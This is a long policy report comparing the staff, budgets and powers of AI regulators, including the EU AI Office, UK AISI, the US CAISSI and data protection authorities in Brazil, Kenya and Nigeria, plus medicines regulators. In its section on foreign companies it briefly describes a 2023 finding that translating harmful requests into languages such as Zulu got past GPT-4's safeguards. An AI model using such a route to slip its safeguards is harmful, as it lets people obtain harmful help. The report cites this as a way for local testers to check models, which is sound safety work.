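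| Pay | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Above normal civil-service rates | Federal scales, with caps |
| Access to models | Compulsory since August 2026 | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power over developers | Fines, corrective orders, exclusion from the market | None | None |

### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different parts of it.

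| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned, 80 of them still to be hired | Whole office |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole office, with about 30 on the AI Act |
| September 2025 | More than 125, and 35 more planned by the end of the year | Whole office |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office, with over 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | Safety unit |
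| July 2026 | 71 | Safety and compliance units together |
| September 2026 | About 40 | Safety unit |

The largest staff figure includes people who do not work on enforcement. The original plan for the European Commission's AI Office had five departments, three of which dealt with robotics and research excellence, innovation, and AI for the good of society (Euronews, 2024). The office took about two years to reach the planned 140 staff. Virkkunen gave the new total to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen's reply, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

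Two units handle enforcement, one for regulation and compliance and one for safety. Together they had 71 people when the new powers took effect, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the 36-person unit that Stan described that week is the safety unit, the compliance unit had about 35. A few departures, or a different way of counting trainees and staff on loan, could explain the small differences between the safety unit's three totals for 2026 ("over 40", 36 and "about 40").

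The figure of 38 extra staff is more misleading. On 31 July the Associated Press wrote, in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), that the EU was expanding the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. But in *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice open until 8 September, the European Commission describes about 40 contract posts that it expects to fill during 2027. These are probably the same posts. If so, none of the extra staff were at work when enforcement began, and the Commission can still postpone or cancel the posts if the 2027 budget doesn't cover them.

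Filling all 40 posts without losing anyone would bring the two units to about 111 staff. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss called for more than 200 in those units by the end of 2025. Voss (2024) pointed out in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the European Commission had promised a team of 200 for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The number of staff enforcing the AI Act has more than doubled since Voss counted 30, but is now only about a third of what he asked for.

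More recently, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the European Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech technology site. The item compares the 160 with the current 36, so the letter presumably concerns the safety unit, since the office as a whole already has nearly 160. Reaching 160 in four years would require growth of about 45 percent a year. Most of that growth would fall under the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating. Until then, AI Founders expects the office to act mostly on complaints and to check few companies on its own initiative.

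### Why the AI Office hires slowly

People mention pay most often as the obstacle to hiring at the EU AI Office. Job adverts from 2025 offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so these are good salaries by most standards, as Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, has said. But technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Because the EU's pay scales are rigid, managers can't offer the right candidate much more than the advertised salary.

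Recruits must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including the British and American ones who have worked at frontier developers. There is pressure to balance recruits among the 27 member states, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing interviewed by Transformer, thought this was more likely an unspoken political wish than a written rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that there are very few European AI experts, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

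Hiring also takes time. Candidates for the 2027 posts register in the EU's general recruitment database and fill in a separate form for the AI Office. When a vacancy arises, staff search the forms for the best matches. Selected candidates may have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test and then an interview, and passing both does not guarantee a job. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, renewable up to a total of six years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

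Senior posts have been slow to fill too. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant the following September. By the end of July 2026 it had gone to Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings in outside experts from universities, companies and civil society, took at least eight months to fill. Applications closed in September 2025, and campaigners complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The European Commission had appointed the members by June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026).

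Despite the low pay, the AI Office's safety unit attracted early recruits including the researcher Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. They presumably came for the work, since the AI Office is the only one of the three bodies that can enforce a law. A few dozen such people would make a strong unit, but at least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025.

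The recruitment notice also shows how thinly new staff would be spread. It lists posts for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technologist posts alone cover ten specialisms, including AI chips, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the economics of AI. If half of the 40 posts went to technologists, there would be an average of two people for each specialism.

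### Strong powers and a growing workload

The AI Office has the strongest powers of any regulator covered here. The European Commission can demand information from developers, fine them, interview their staff during an investigation, and shut their models out of the EU market. Fines for AI practices that the Act bans go up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Before August 2026, the EU had to rely on developers' goodwill for access to models. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which helps the Commission with technical questions.

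The EU answers its critics that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). In October 2026, Voss, who wanted the larger staff, described enforcement as "not on the level" it should be, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The size of the fines does not resolve his concern, because fines deter only if somebody can catch violations, and 71 people have to cover every provider of general-purpose models.

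Under the amended Act, the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some systems stay with national authorities, including those for border control and some used by financial institutions, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Centralising this work makes sense because one office can examine a chatbot and its model together. But it means the compliance unit has to monitor consumer products as well as models, and the extra staff for this will arrive in 2027 at the earliest.

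### How the UK built a larger team without a law

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 150 staff in December 2024, by Voss's count. By August 2025 it had about 250, about 90 of them technical. Its website has since put the technical staff at more than 100, with experience from companies, universities and nonprofits. AISI's August 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes it as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks. The advert is promotional, but no other government body whose figures are public comes close.

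The institute avoided most of the obstacles that slow the AI Office down. It can pay more than the civil service normally does, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its founders deliberately set it up outside much of the usual Whitehall procedure, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, compared it to a start-up inside the government. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. In October 2026 the Treasury announced another £120 million, which may cover several years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

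The two bodies' different work explains part of the difference in speed. UK AISI's researchers can spend all their time on advanced models, while the AI Office has well over 100 legal responsibilities and needs lawyers and case managers to carry them out. A regulator that has to defend its decisions in court cannot employ only researchers. Even so, the UK's record suggests that rigid hiring rules have delayed the EU considerably. Both bodies recruit from the same small group of people, and UK AISI, which has flexible hiring rules, has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office.

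The institute has access to models because developers allow it. In May 2024 a parliamentary committee expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. Access has since improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

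In the same debate, a peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. Whether or not this affected the institute's own access, it shows a weakness of relying on agreement, because a developer's home government can block access that the developer is willing to give. A British law requiring access wouldn't entirely solve this, since the models and their makers are mostly in the United States, but it would give a British minister more to bargain with.

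Ministers have shown little interest in such a law for the institute. Asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, a minister replied that sector regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A question in October 2025 about binding regulatory functions got much the same answer (Parallel Parliament). In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's job was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When an MP objected in May that voluntary commitments were not enough, the minister pointed to existing rules and to new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief).

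One argument for keeping the institute as it is, without enforcement powers, is that developers may be more willing to share an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, with researchers who can't fine them. But the sector regulators that ministers mentioned oversee how hospitals, banks and employers use AI, and none of them is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release.

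The institute's leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, who helped build its research teams, stepped down as full-time chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Two directors have replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director listed on its website, and in November they signed de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). An organisation with 100 technical staff can probably carry on through such changes, but a much smaller one may not.

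### How CAISSI lost ground

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has had three names in three years. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before it took its current name. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

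At $300,000 per person including overheads, the figure used earlier for a licensing office, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre could also borrow staff from other agencies or use government computers for free. But some bills in Congress would make this very small organisation responsible for licensing reviews or for evaluators inside companies. The June draft would have raised its budget tenfold, to $100 million a year.

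The centre got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Since then the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as the centre's acting director. Other staff have left too. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

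In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that political pressure could change or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a bigger budget would increase the centre's capacity but would not restore its independence.

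The centre has stopped publishing its findings, which probably does more harm than its lack of a director. An executive order asks companies to submit models for review but doesn't require them to, so the centre influenced them mainly through what it published. Published findings could also help governments that lack their own testers. The centre may still be testing models competently, but nobody outside it can check.

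In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether they comply. CAISSI would be the natural choice to do this, but it had lost two directors in the preceding five months.

A testing centre that a law relies on may have closed or changed by the time the law takes effect. It takes years to assemble people who can evaluate a frontier model, and they can leave within a few months, mostly for better-paid jobs. A legislature can give an agency's budget and legal status some protection, but it can't make experts stay if nobody publishes their office's work.

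### South Korea

Unlike the UK and the United States, South Korea has a national law that covers frontier models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks and report on this to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to correct a violation.

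The Korean AI Safety Institute does the technical work. It opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research institute, with a plan to grow to about 30 people. That would make it close in size to the EU AI Office's safety unit, though South Korea has about a ninth of the EU's population. Like UK AISI, the institute is a research body, not a regulator, so an enforcement case would need its experts to work with the ministry's officials.

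The penalties are the weak part of South Korea's system. The highest administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. A cluster of 60,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $2,000 a minute, so the maximum fine equals ten minutes of computing. Even if the ministry caught every violation, a frontier developer would lose almost nothing by paying. A large Korean company may obey anyway because it depends on the government in other ways and cares about its reputation at home, but a foreign developer has less reason to comply.

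### National authorities in the EU

The AI Office handles general-purpose models, but member states enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. Each state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date, including Germany. The exact number depends on whether an authority counts as named when the government has announced it but not yet passed the law confirming it. Delays continued into February 2026, when Germany suggested extending the deadline for setting up national supervision. Ireland wanted the other governments to consider either an extension or a pause before the European Commission took late states to court, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

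The delays have done less damage than they might have, because the hardest rules have also been postponed. The Council of the EU notes that most requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, were originally due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. They now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. This gives national authorities at least another year to recruit, but it also delays protection for the people the rules were meant to protect.

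Ireland was fairly early, naming 15 authorities in September 2025, including its central bank, data protection commission, medicines regulator and railway regulator. These regulators have the advantage of already knowing their industries and having powers over them. A medical device inspector who learns something about AI may be more useful in a hospital than an AI specialist with no experience of hospitals.

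The disadvantage is that 15 bodies may all need the same scarce specialists. If each hired two technical staff, Ireland would need 30, nearly as many as the AI Office's safety unit has for the whole EU. Ireland planned a national AI office to coordinate the 15 bodies and give them shared access to technical experts, which is sensible if the office can find them. A railway regulator with one AI case a year would have too little work for a full-time specialist, but a shared team of six or eight could be busy all year. However, a government can meet its legal duty to name an authority at almost no cost, by adding AI to an agency's tasks without giving it new staff or money. The number of authorities named on time would therefore be a poor measure of capacity even if everyone agreed on that number.

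### The Federal Trade Commission and existing powers

A general regulator can also act without any AI law. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

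The FTC is using its decades-old power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. This requires fewer technical staff than judging whether a model is safe. If a company told its customers that it tested models in a sealed environment, but its emails show that engineers knew the environment was connected to the internet, a lawyer can build a deception case without running the model. The FTC also has many more lawyers and investigators than CAISSI has staff of any kind. It had about 1,300 employees in 2024, though its chairman told Congress the next year that the number was heading towards 1,100. Most of them work on mergers, fraud and other matters that have little to do with AI.

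Deception cases are a limited way to regulate frontier models because they depend on what a company has promised, so a developer that promises little is harder to accuse. An unfairness case doesn't need a promise, but the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers, and it may need technical experts to do that. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order.

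Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. That is a lot of influence for an agency with no AI statute, but it comes after the incidents. The FTC's consumer protection powers don't let it require a test before a model's release.

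## The staff and powers of AI regulators in middle- and low-income countries

Most middle- and low-income countries would have to regulate AI the way the FTC does, with a law written for something else. Usually this is a data protection law, enforced by a data protection authority, which supervises how companies and public bodies handle personal information. Some governments rely on a technology ministry instead. The six countries below range from Brazil, which is upper-middle-income, to Uganda, long classed as low-income. Dollar figures are approximate.

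| Country | Who would enforce AI rules | Staff | Money | Main powers | One enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Data protection agency (ANPD) | 157, or 218 with contractors and interns (2025) | No figure in its annual report | Suspending the use of data; fines up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million | July 2024: stopped Meta training AI on Brazilians' posts |
| India | IT ministry, advised by an AI Safety Institute | No single payroll to count | $2.4 million over five years for "safe and trusted AI" | Blocking orders; ending platforms' legal protection for users' posts | January 2026: gave X 72 hours to act on its Grok chatbot |
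| Vietnam | Ministry of Science and Technology | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure | An AI law since March 2026; blocking orders | May 2025: ordered telecom companies to block Telegram |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Commission | No figure in its annual report | $3.3 million in "compliance revenue" (2025) | Fines up to 2% of annual revenue | February 2025: fined Meta $32.8 million |
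| Kenya | Data Protection Commissioner | Roughly 100 (2025) | $6.7 million (year to June 2025) | Fines up to $39,000 or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | 2023: suspended the iris-scanning company Worldcoin |
| Uganda | Personal Data Protection Office | No reliable public figure | No reliable public figure | Orders to companies; criminal prosecution | July 2025: first criminal conviction, of a digital lender's director |

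The staff figures in the annual reports from Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria are office-wide totals that don't separate technical staff from lawyers and administrators. None of the reports gives the number of employees who could test an AI system.

### Why data protection authorities get the job

In many countries, data protection authorities already have some legal power over AI. *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa*, an article for the IAPP, a professional association of privacy specialists, counted 39 African countries with data protection laws. In 35 of them, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions made only by a machine. If a bank there lets an algorithm refuse loans, the authority can investigate without an AI law. The article expects these authorities to become "proxy regulators" of AI. Adding a task to an office that already has investigators and a complaints desk is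 also cheaper than setting up a new one.

Some regulators have already used these powers. Morocco's authority banned facial recognition from 2019 until the end of 2020. In 2023, Senegal's authority refused to let a company use the technology to monitor its employees. Officials could make both decisions without testing an algorithm, since they mainly had to know what the system was for and whose faces it would scan. The company using the system was also in the country, where inspectors could reach it.

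Much of this experience is useful for enforcing the simpler AI rules. Officials who handle reports of data breaches could sort AI incident reports, at least the obvious ones. They also read companies' risk assessments for new systems, which is close to a governance audit. They know how to demand documents and write an order that a court will uphold. But they don't learn from this work how to check a training-compute figure or test whether a model can break into a network. They may also lack the authority to do so, because a model can help someone make a weapon without processing any personal data.

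Data protection authorities are often weak. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022), in *Understanding the Challenges Data*, describe new regulators with small budgets and "skeleton staff", often inside or funded by the ministries they are supposed to supervise. Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* compared the laws behind 36 authorities and found that 11 protect the head of the authority from undue removal, 11 don't, and 14 are unclear. Independence matters for AI regulation because governments buy a lot of AI, including facial recognition for the police.

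### Brazil's agency and its missed targets

ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, is the best documented of the six bodies, mainly because it publishes its failures. According to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026), ANPD started with 36 posts and no staff of its own, so it borrowed everyone from other public bodies. ANPD told the lower house of Congress that its staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 157 in 2025. Borrowed staff tend to return to the bodies that lent them, and turnover in 2025 was 27.6 percent, or about 43 people in an office of that size. The agency counted this as a success because its target was to stay below 35 percent.

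Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, finished no sanction cases in 2025. The six it finished in 2024 took 609 days on average, more than double its baseline of 288. That is a little faster than the EU's first decision against X, though the Brazilian cases were presumably simpler. The ANPD also published neither of the two rules it had planned for 2025. It completed only about a third of its planned purchases, so a bigger budget would not have helped much in the short run. It did better at work that doesn't end in a formal decision. It had planned to look into facial recognition during 2024 and 2025, particularly in places open to the public, and carried out 27 checks.

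The government authorised 213 temporary staff to work at ANPD for up to five years, and the agency scheduled eight working days of in-person technical training for them in April 2026. A law of February 2026 also gave ANPD its own career track, with 200 permanent posts for specialists. *Cronologia* (Palhares and Villela, 2026) puts the potential workforce at more than 400. That number depends on filling the permanent posts, and ANPD's *Voto de Diretor(a) Relator(a) 6*, a ruling on an information request made in August 2026, still refers to a "possible" recruitment competition.

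Since September 2025, Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, has been responsible for protecting children online, which covers age checks, video games and advertising. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would also have it coordinate AI regulation. ANPD has started a pilot "sandbox", in which companies try out AI systems under its supervision. This is a sensible way for officials to learn, but a few trials won't prepare them to evaluate a frontier model.

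### Kenya's accounts

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner handles every kind of privacy complaint in a country of more than 50 million people. It had KSh 860 million (about $6.7 million) in the year to June 2025, according to the *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. That is about two-thirds of what the US government's AI testing centre gets.

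The only clue to the number of staff is the auditor's remark that two employees with disabilities make up about 2 percent of the workforce. With rounding, that implies between 80 and 133 people. Staff cost KSh 205 million a year, or about $16,000 each if there are 100 of them. That may be a good wage in Nairobi, but the office lists keeping staff among its main risks because companies also want data protection experts. Three of the 11 senior people it profiles have degrees in computing or IT, including the heads of complaints and compliance. This training is useful for investigating a database, but it isn't evidence of expertise in AI.

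The office received 2,071 complaints during the year and says it resolved 1,988. It fell a few short of its target of 50 audits, partly because some private organisations couldn't afford the auditors it had accredited. The Treasury also released money late. Making companies pay for their own audits saves the state money only if they can afford it, and while frontier developers can, a Kenyan start-up may not be able to.

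The audit is of limited help in judging the office's capacity. The Auditor-General found the accounts in order and criticised the office for employing too few people with disabilities and for having no climate change unit. Her opinion doesn't cover the office's description of its own performance, and the audit doesn't mention that the office reports 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in the text of that description but 16 and 20 in a table a few pages later.

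The office's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost KSh 12.6 billion, according to Njaaga (2025), in *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. The average per year is nearly three times the office's recent annual budget. But the plan only sets out what the office wants to do, and the money has to come from later budgets. The office will also have to carry out the plan under a new commissioner. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported in August that the government had begun looking for a successor to the first commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, whose single six-year term was ending.

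### Nigeria's private auditors

Nigeria relies on private firms for much of its compliance checking. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 306 licensed "compliance organisations", up from 138 in 2022, which audit companies and help them follow the law. The arrangement lets a small regulator oversee a large economy. However, companies choose and pay these firms, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under an audit system that produced many false reports.

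Audit coverage is also low. By the end of 2025 the commission had registered 38,661 organisations as handling important amounts of data and counted 3,327 audit returns for 2024–2025, or about one for every 12 organisations. A breakdown by sector adds up to only 2,224 returns, with 897 from finance and 42 from the public sector, even though President Tinubu had ordered every ministry and agency to comply.

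In August 2025 the commission sent compliance notices to 1,368 organisations, according to Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations into Noncompliance with Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025). It carried out 146 investigations that year, down from 213 in 2024. At that pace, investigating every organisation that received a notice would take more than nine years.

The fall might reflect a shortage of investigators, or the commission's policy of being "restorative rather than punitive", which is closer to what Holland calls forbearance. The commission's description of its work suggests that lawyers do most of it. It says the easiest way to spot an offender is to read the company's privacy notice, since many companies copy theirs from someone else. The nearest it comes to examining an AI system is in automated credit scoring, where it reports a "strong suspicion" that lenders turn people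 down without telling them why. To confirm this, someone would have to obtain a lender's model and test it.

### India, Vietnam and Uganda

In 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a public AI programme, with a budget of about ₹104 billion over five years. Of this, ₹205 million, or 0.2 percent, was for "safe and trusted AI". India's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, works through universities and research institutes, so it has no single staff to count. It gives the government research and advice, but the IT ministry has the legal powers.

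India's IT ministry tried something like licensing in March 2024, when it issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before releasing "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. The advisory didn't say who would examine the models or how long that would take.

Vietnam's general AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires some high-risk ones to pass a conformity assessment. Existing systems have at least a year to comply, so it is too early to judge the law by its results. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads the work and will need laboratories and assessors to certify high-risk systems, but nobody has published how many it has.

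Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office belongs to the government's IT authority. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports that Uganda won its first criminal data conviction in July 2025, six years after its data protection law passed, and imprisoned the director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent. The same month, the office found that Google had failed to register with it and had sent Ugandans' data abroad unlawfully. Google had argued, as the lender's director could not, that it didn't need to register because it had no establishment in Uganda. The office gave it 30 days to register.

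### Getting a foreign company to comply

Few frontier developers are based outside the United States and China. China can demand records from its own companies through its filing system, but a regulator in Nigeria or Kenya has to seek the same records from a company whose engineers, servers and bank accounts are mostly abroad. The law may formally cover that company, as Nigeria's does, but officials still need someone to deliver the order to and leverage over the company.

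Brazil's order against Meta is the clearest test. On 26 June 2024 Meta's new privacy policy took effect, which allowed it to train AI on Brazilians' public posts. On 2 July the country's data protection authority, ANPD, told Meta to stop, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it disobeyed. Meta called the decision a step backwards for innovation but complied. Two weeks later it withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil. At the end of August ANPD let the training resume under a plan in which Meta would tell users about it, make objecting easier, and leave out the data of anyone under 18.

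The fine of about $9,000 a day can't explain why Meta complied, since Meta earned that much roughly every two seconds that year. But Meta had about 100 million Facebook users in Brazil, an office in São Paulo, and many advertisers. It also knew that Brazilian judges were willing to block a service, because they had blocked WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in 2015 and 2016. The Supreme Court also blocked X across the country after X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024 during a dispute with the court. X returned in October after paying its fines and naming a legal representative.

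ANPD acted within a week, although its ordinary cases took more than a year and a half. It could act quickly because Meta had publicly announced its plans, so nobody had to inspect a model or a dataset. The agency then got Meta to promise changes, but to check that Meta had left out children's posts, it would need access to Meta's training records and people able to search them.

Nigeria's cases against Meta took longer and involved much more money. The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which is separate from the data protection commission, fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 after a 38-month investigation of WhatsApp's privacy policy and other practices. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and both services stayed in the country. The data protection commission imposed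 its own $32.8 million fine in February 2025 and settled with Meta in October.

The size of that settlement is unclear. The commission's "compliance revenue" for all of 2025 was ₦4.99 billion, about a tenth of the original fine, so either Meta paid much less or the money is recorded elsewhere. That year the commission also worked with Meta to translate the data protection law into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A better-funded regulator could have paid a translator, though accepting this help doesn't mean the commission has been captured.

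In both countries the main leverage was the size of the market. In terms of Lindvall and Teorell's inequality, the worst punishment a country can threaten is the loss of its own customers, so its power over a foreign company can't be much greater than what those customers are worth to the company. They are worth a lot in Brazil and in India, which OpenAI has called its second-largest market, and very little in Uganda. Their value also depends on the company's business. Meta sells advertising in Nigeria, but a frontier developer might have millions of free users there and hardly any income, so leaving would save it money.

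Kenya had a different advantage over Worldcoin. Officials could stop the company on the street because it needed people to queue at its iris scanners. The Office of the Auditor-General reproduces a list of difficulties faced by the data protection office, including the "reluctance" of companies such as Facebook to follow its rules. This reluctance is unsurprising, given that the maximum fine is $39,000.

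Governments can also block a chatbot. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after users used it to produce sexual images of real people. India threatened to remove X's legal protection for what its users post, and officials said X then deleted more than 600 accounts. Blocking requires few technical staff because local telecom companies carry it out. But it is a poor way to get information, because a developer that loses access to a country has no more reason to hand over its safety tests. Blocking also deprives local users of a tool they may depend on.

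Vietnam's law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point in the country, and some of them to have an office or authorised representative there. This lets the regulator deliver an order, but it may not get the regulator the records, since a local representative probably can't access servers abroad.

Some access doesn't require the developer's help. A regulator can buy a subscription to a commercial model and test it, which gives it black-box access for about $20 a month. If a company publishes its model's weights, officials don't need permission to download them and examine the model's internals, but they would lack the staff and chips to do it. Local testers might also find problems that a laboratory in London would miss. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu often got past GPT-4's safeguards. Developers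 have improved their models since then, but a Nigerian office with a few engineers could usefully check whether a new model is as careful in Hausa as in English. It couldn't test an unreleased model this way, or one with its safeguards switched off.

### What readiness indexes measure

Because so few staffing figures exist, people often compare countries by their AI readiness scores. UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which dozens of countries have used, covers five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology. A typical assessment combines statistics, such as internet access and research spending, with answers to questions about whether a country has an AI strategy or a data protection law. UNESCO designed it to help governments see what they are missing, not to rank them. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a ranking, which in 2024 scored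 188 countries on 40 indicators.

The results of these surveys are weak evidence that a state can enforce a rule, because they mostly record conditions that make enforcement easier. Suppose an index is the average of ten indicators, each scored out of 100. A country that raises its broadband score from 40 to 80 gains four points overall, but its overall score may not change at all if its regulator hires its first employee who can test a model. A country also gets credit for passing a law, whether or not anyone enforces it.

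Lesotho passed a data protection law in 2011 but more than a decade later hadn't appointed the commission to enforce it, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*. Cenfri also notes that South Africa's regulator, one of the best funded on the continent, couldn't keep its skilled staff. The IAPP article counted 39 African countries with data protection laws and 33 with an authority. A newer count in WeeTracker lists 45 countries with laws and 39 with working authorities. In both counts, six countries had a law but no authority to enforce it.

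Brazil's federal government is developing an index of public bodies' institutional capacity to regulate. ANPD, which helped design the index, says its measures include a body's governance, analysis of the effects of new rules, internal controls and public consultation. A body that did well on all of these would probably write good rules, but it might still be unable to tell whether a company had broken them.

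Counting what regulators do is more promising but has its own problems. The Nigerian commission reports that its training reached 54,180 people in 2025, but about 50,000 of them were civil servants in one state or young people at a lecture in one camp. Its enforcement figures also vary by source. The annual report gives 146 investigations in 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 implementation through investigations* puts the number at 230. IT Pulse quotes the commissioner as saying that 246 investigations had led to 11 significant enforcement actions. Some of these figures may be running totals, though none is labelled as one.

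Case counts can also make an honest regulator look bad. The digital rights group Paradigm Initiative complained that African authorities' activities were "shrouded in secrecy", according to Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative Releases African DPA Report*. ANPD, by contrast, publicly reports that it finished no sanction cases in 2025 and that its earlier ones took 609 days. Readers would probably rank ANPD below an office that publishes only its successes, even though ANPD provides far better evidence.

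## Measured capacity of medicines and aviation regulators across income levels

AI regulators are too new to have much of a record, and the figures they publish about themselves are hard to compare. Medicines and aviation regulators have been at work for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) sends assessors to check medicines regulators against a common list of requirements, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN agency, does the same for air safety. The scores give some idea of how much capacity states manage to build when people understand the task well and outsiders help, but they can't predict how well a country would regulate AI.

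### How WHO grades medicines regulators

WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool divides a medicines regulator's work into nine functions, such as approving products, inspecting factories, testing samples and monitoring side effects. Each function has a list of detailed indicators, more than 250 in all, and assessors look for evidence that the authority meets each one. The result is a maturity level:

| Level | What it means |
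|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | The system is developing and performs some essential functions |
| 3 | The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

An authority has to meet a level's requirements in every function that applies to it, so one neglected function can hold back the rest.

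The authority usually grades itself first. A WHO-led team that includes regulators from other countries then does a formal assessment and writes a plan for closing the gaps. WHO and donors help carry out the plan, and the assessors return to check progress. Many countries have not got past self-grading. In WHO's African region, 45 of the 47 authorities had graded themselves by 2025, but only 15 had been through a formal assessment (WHO, 2025).

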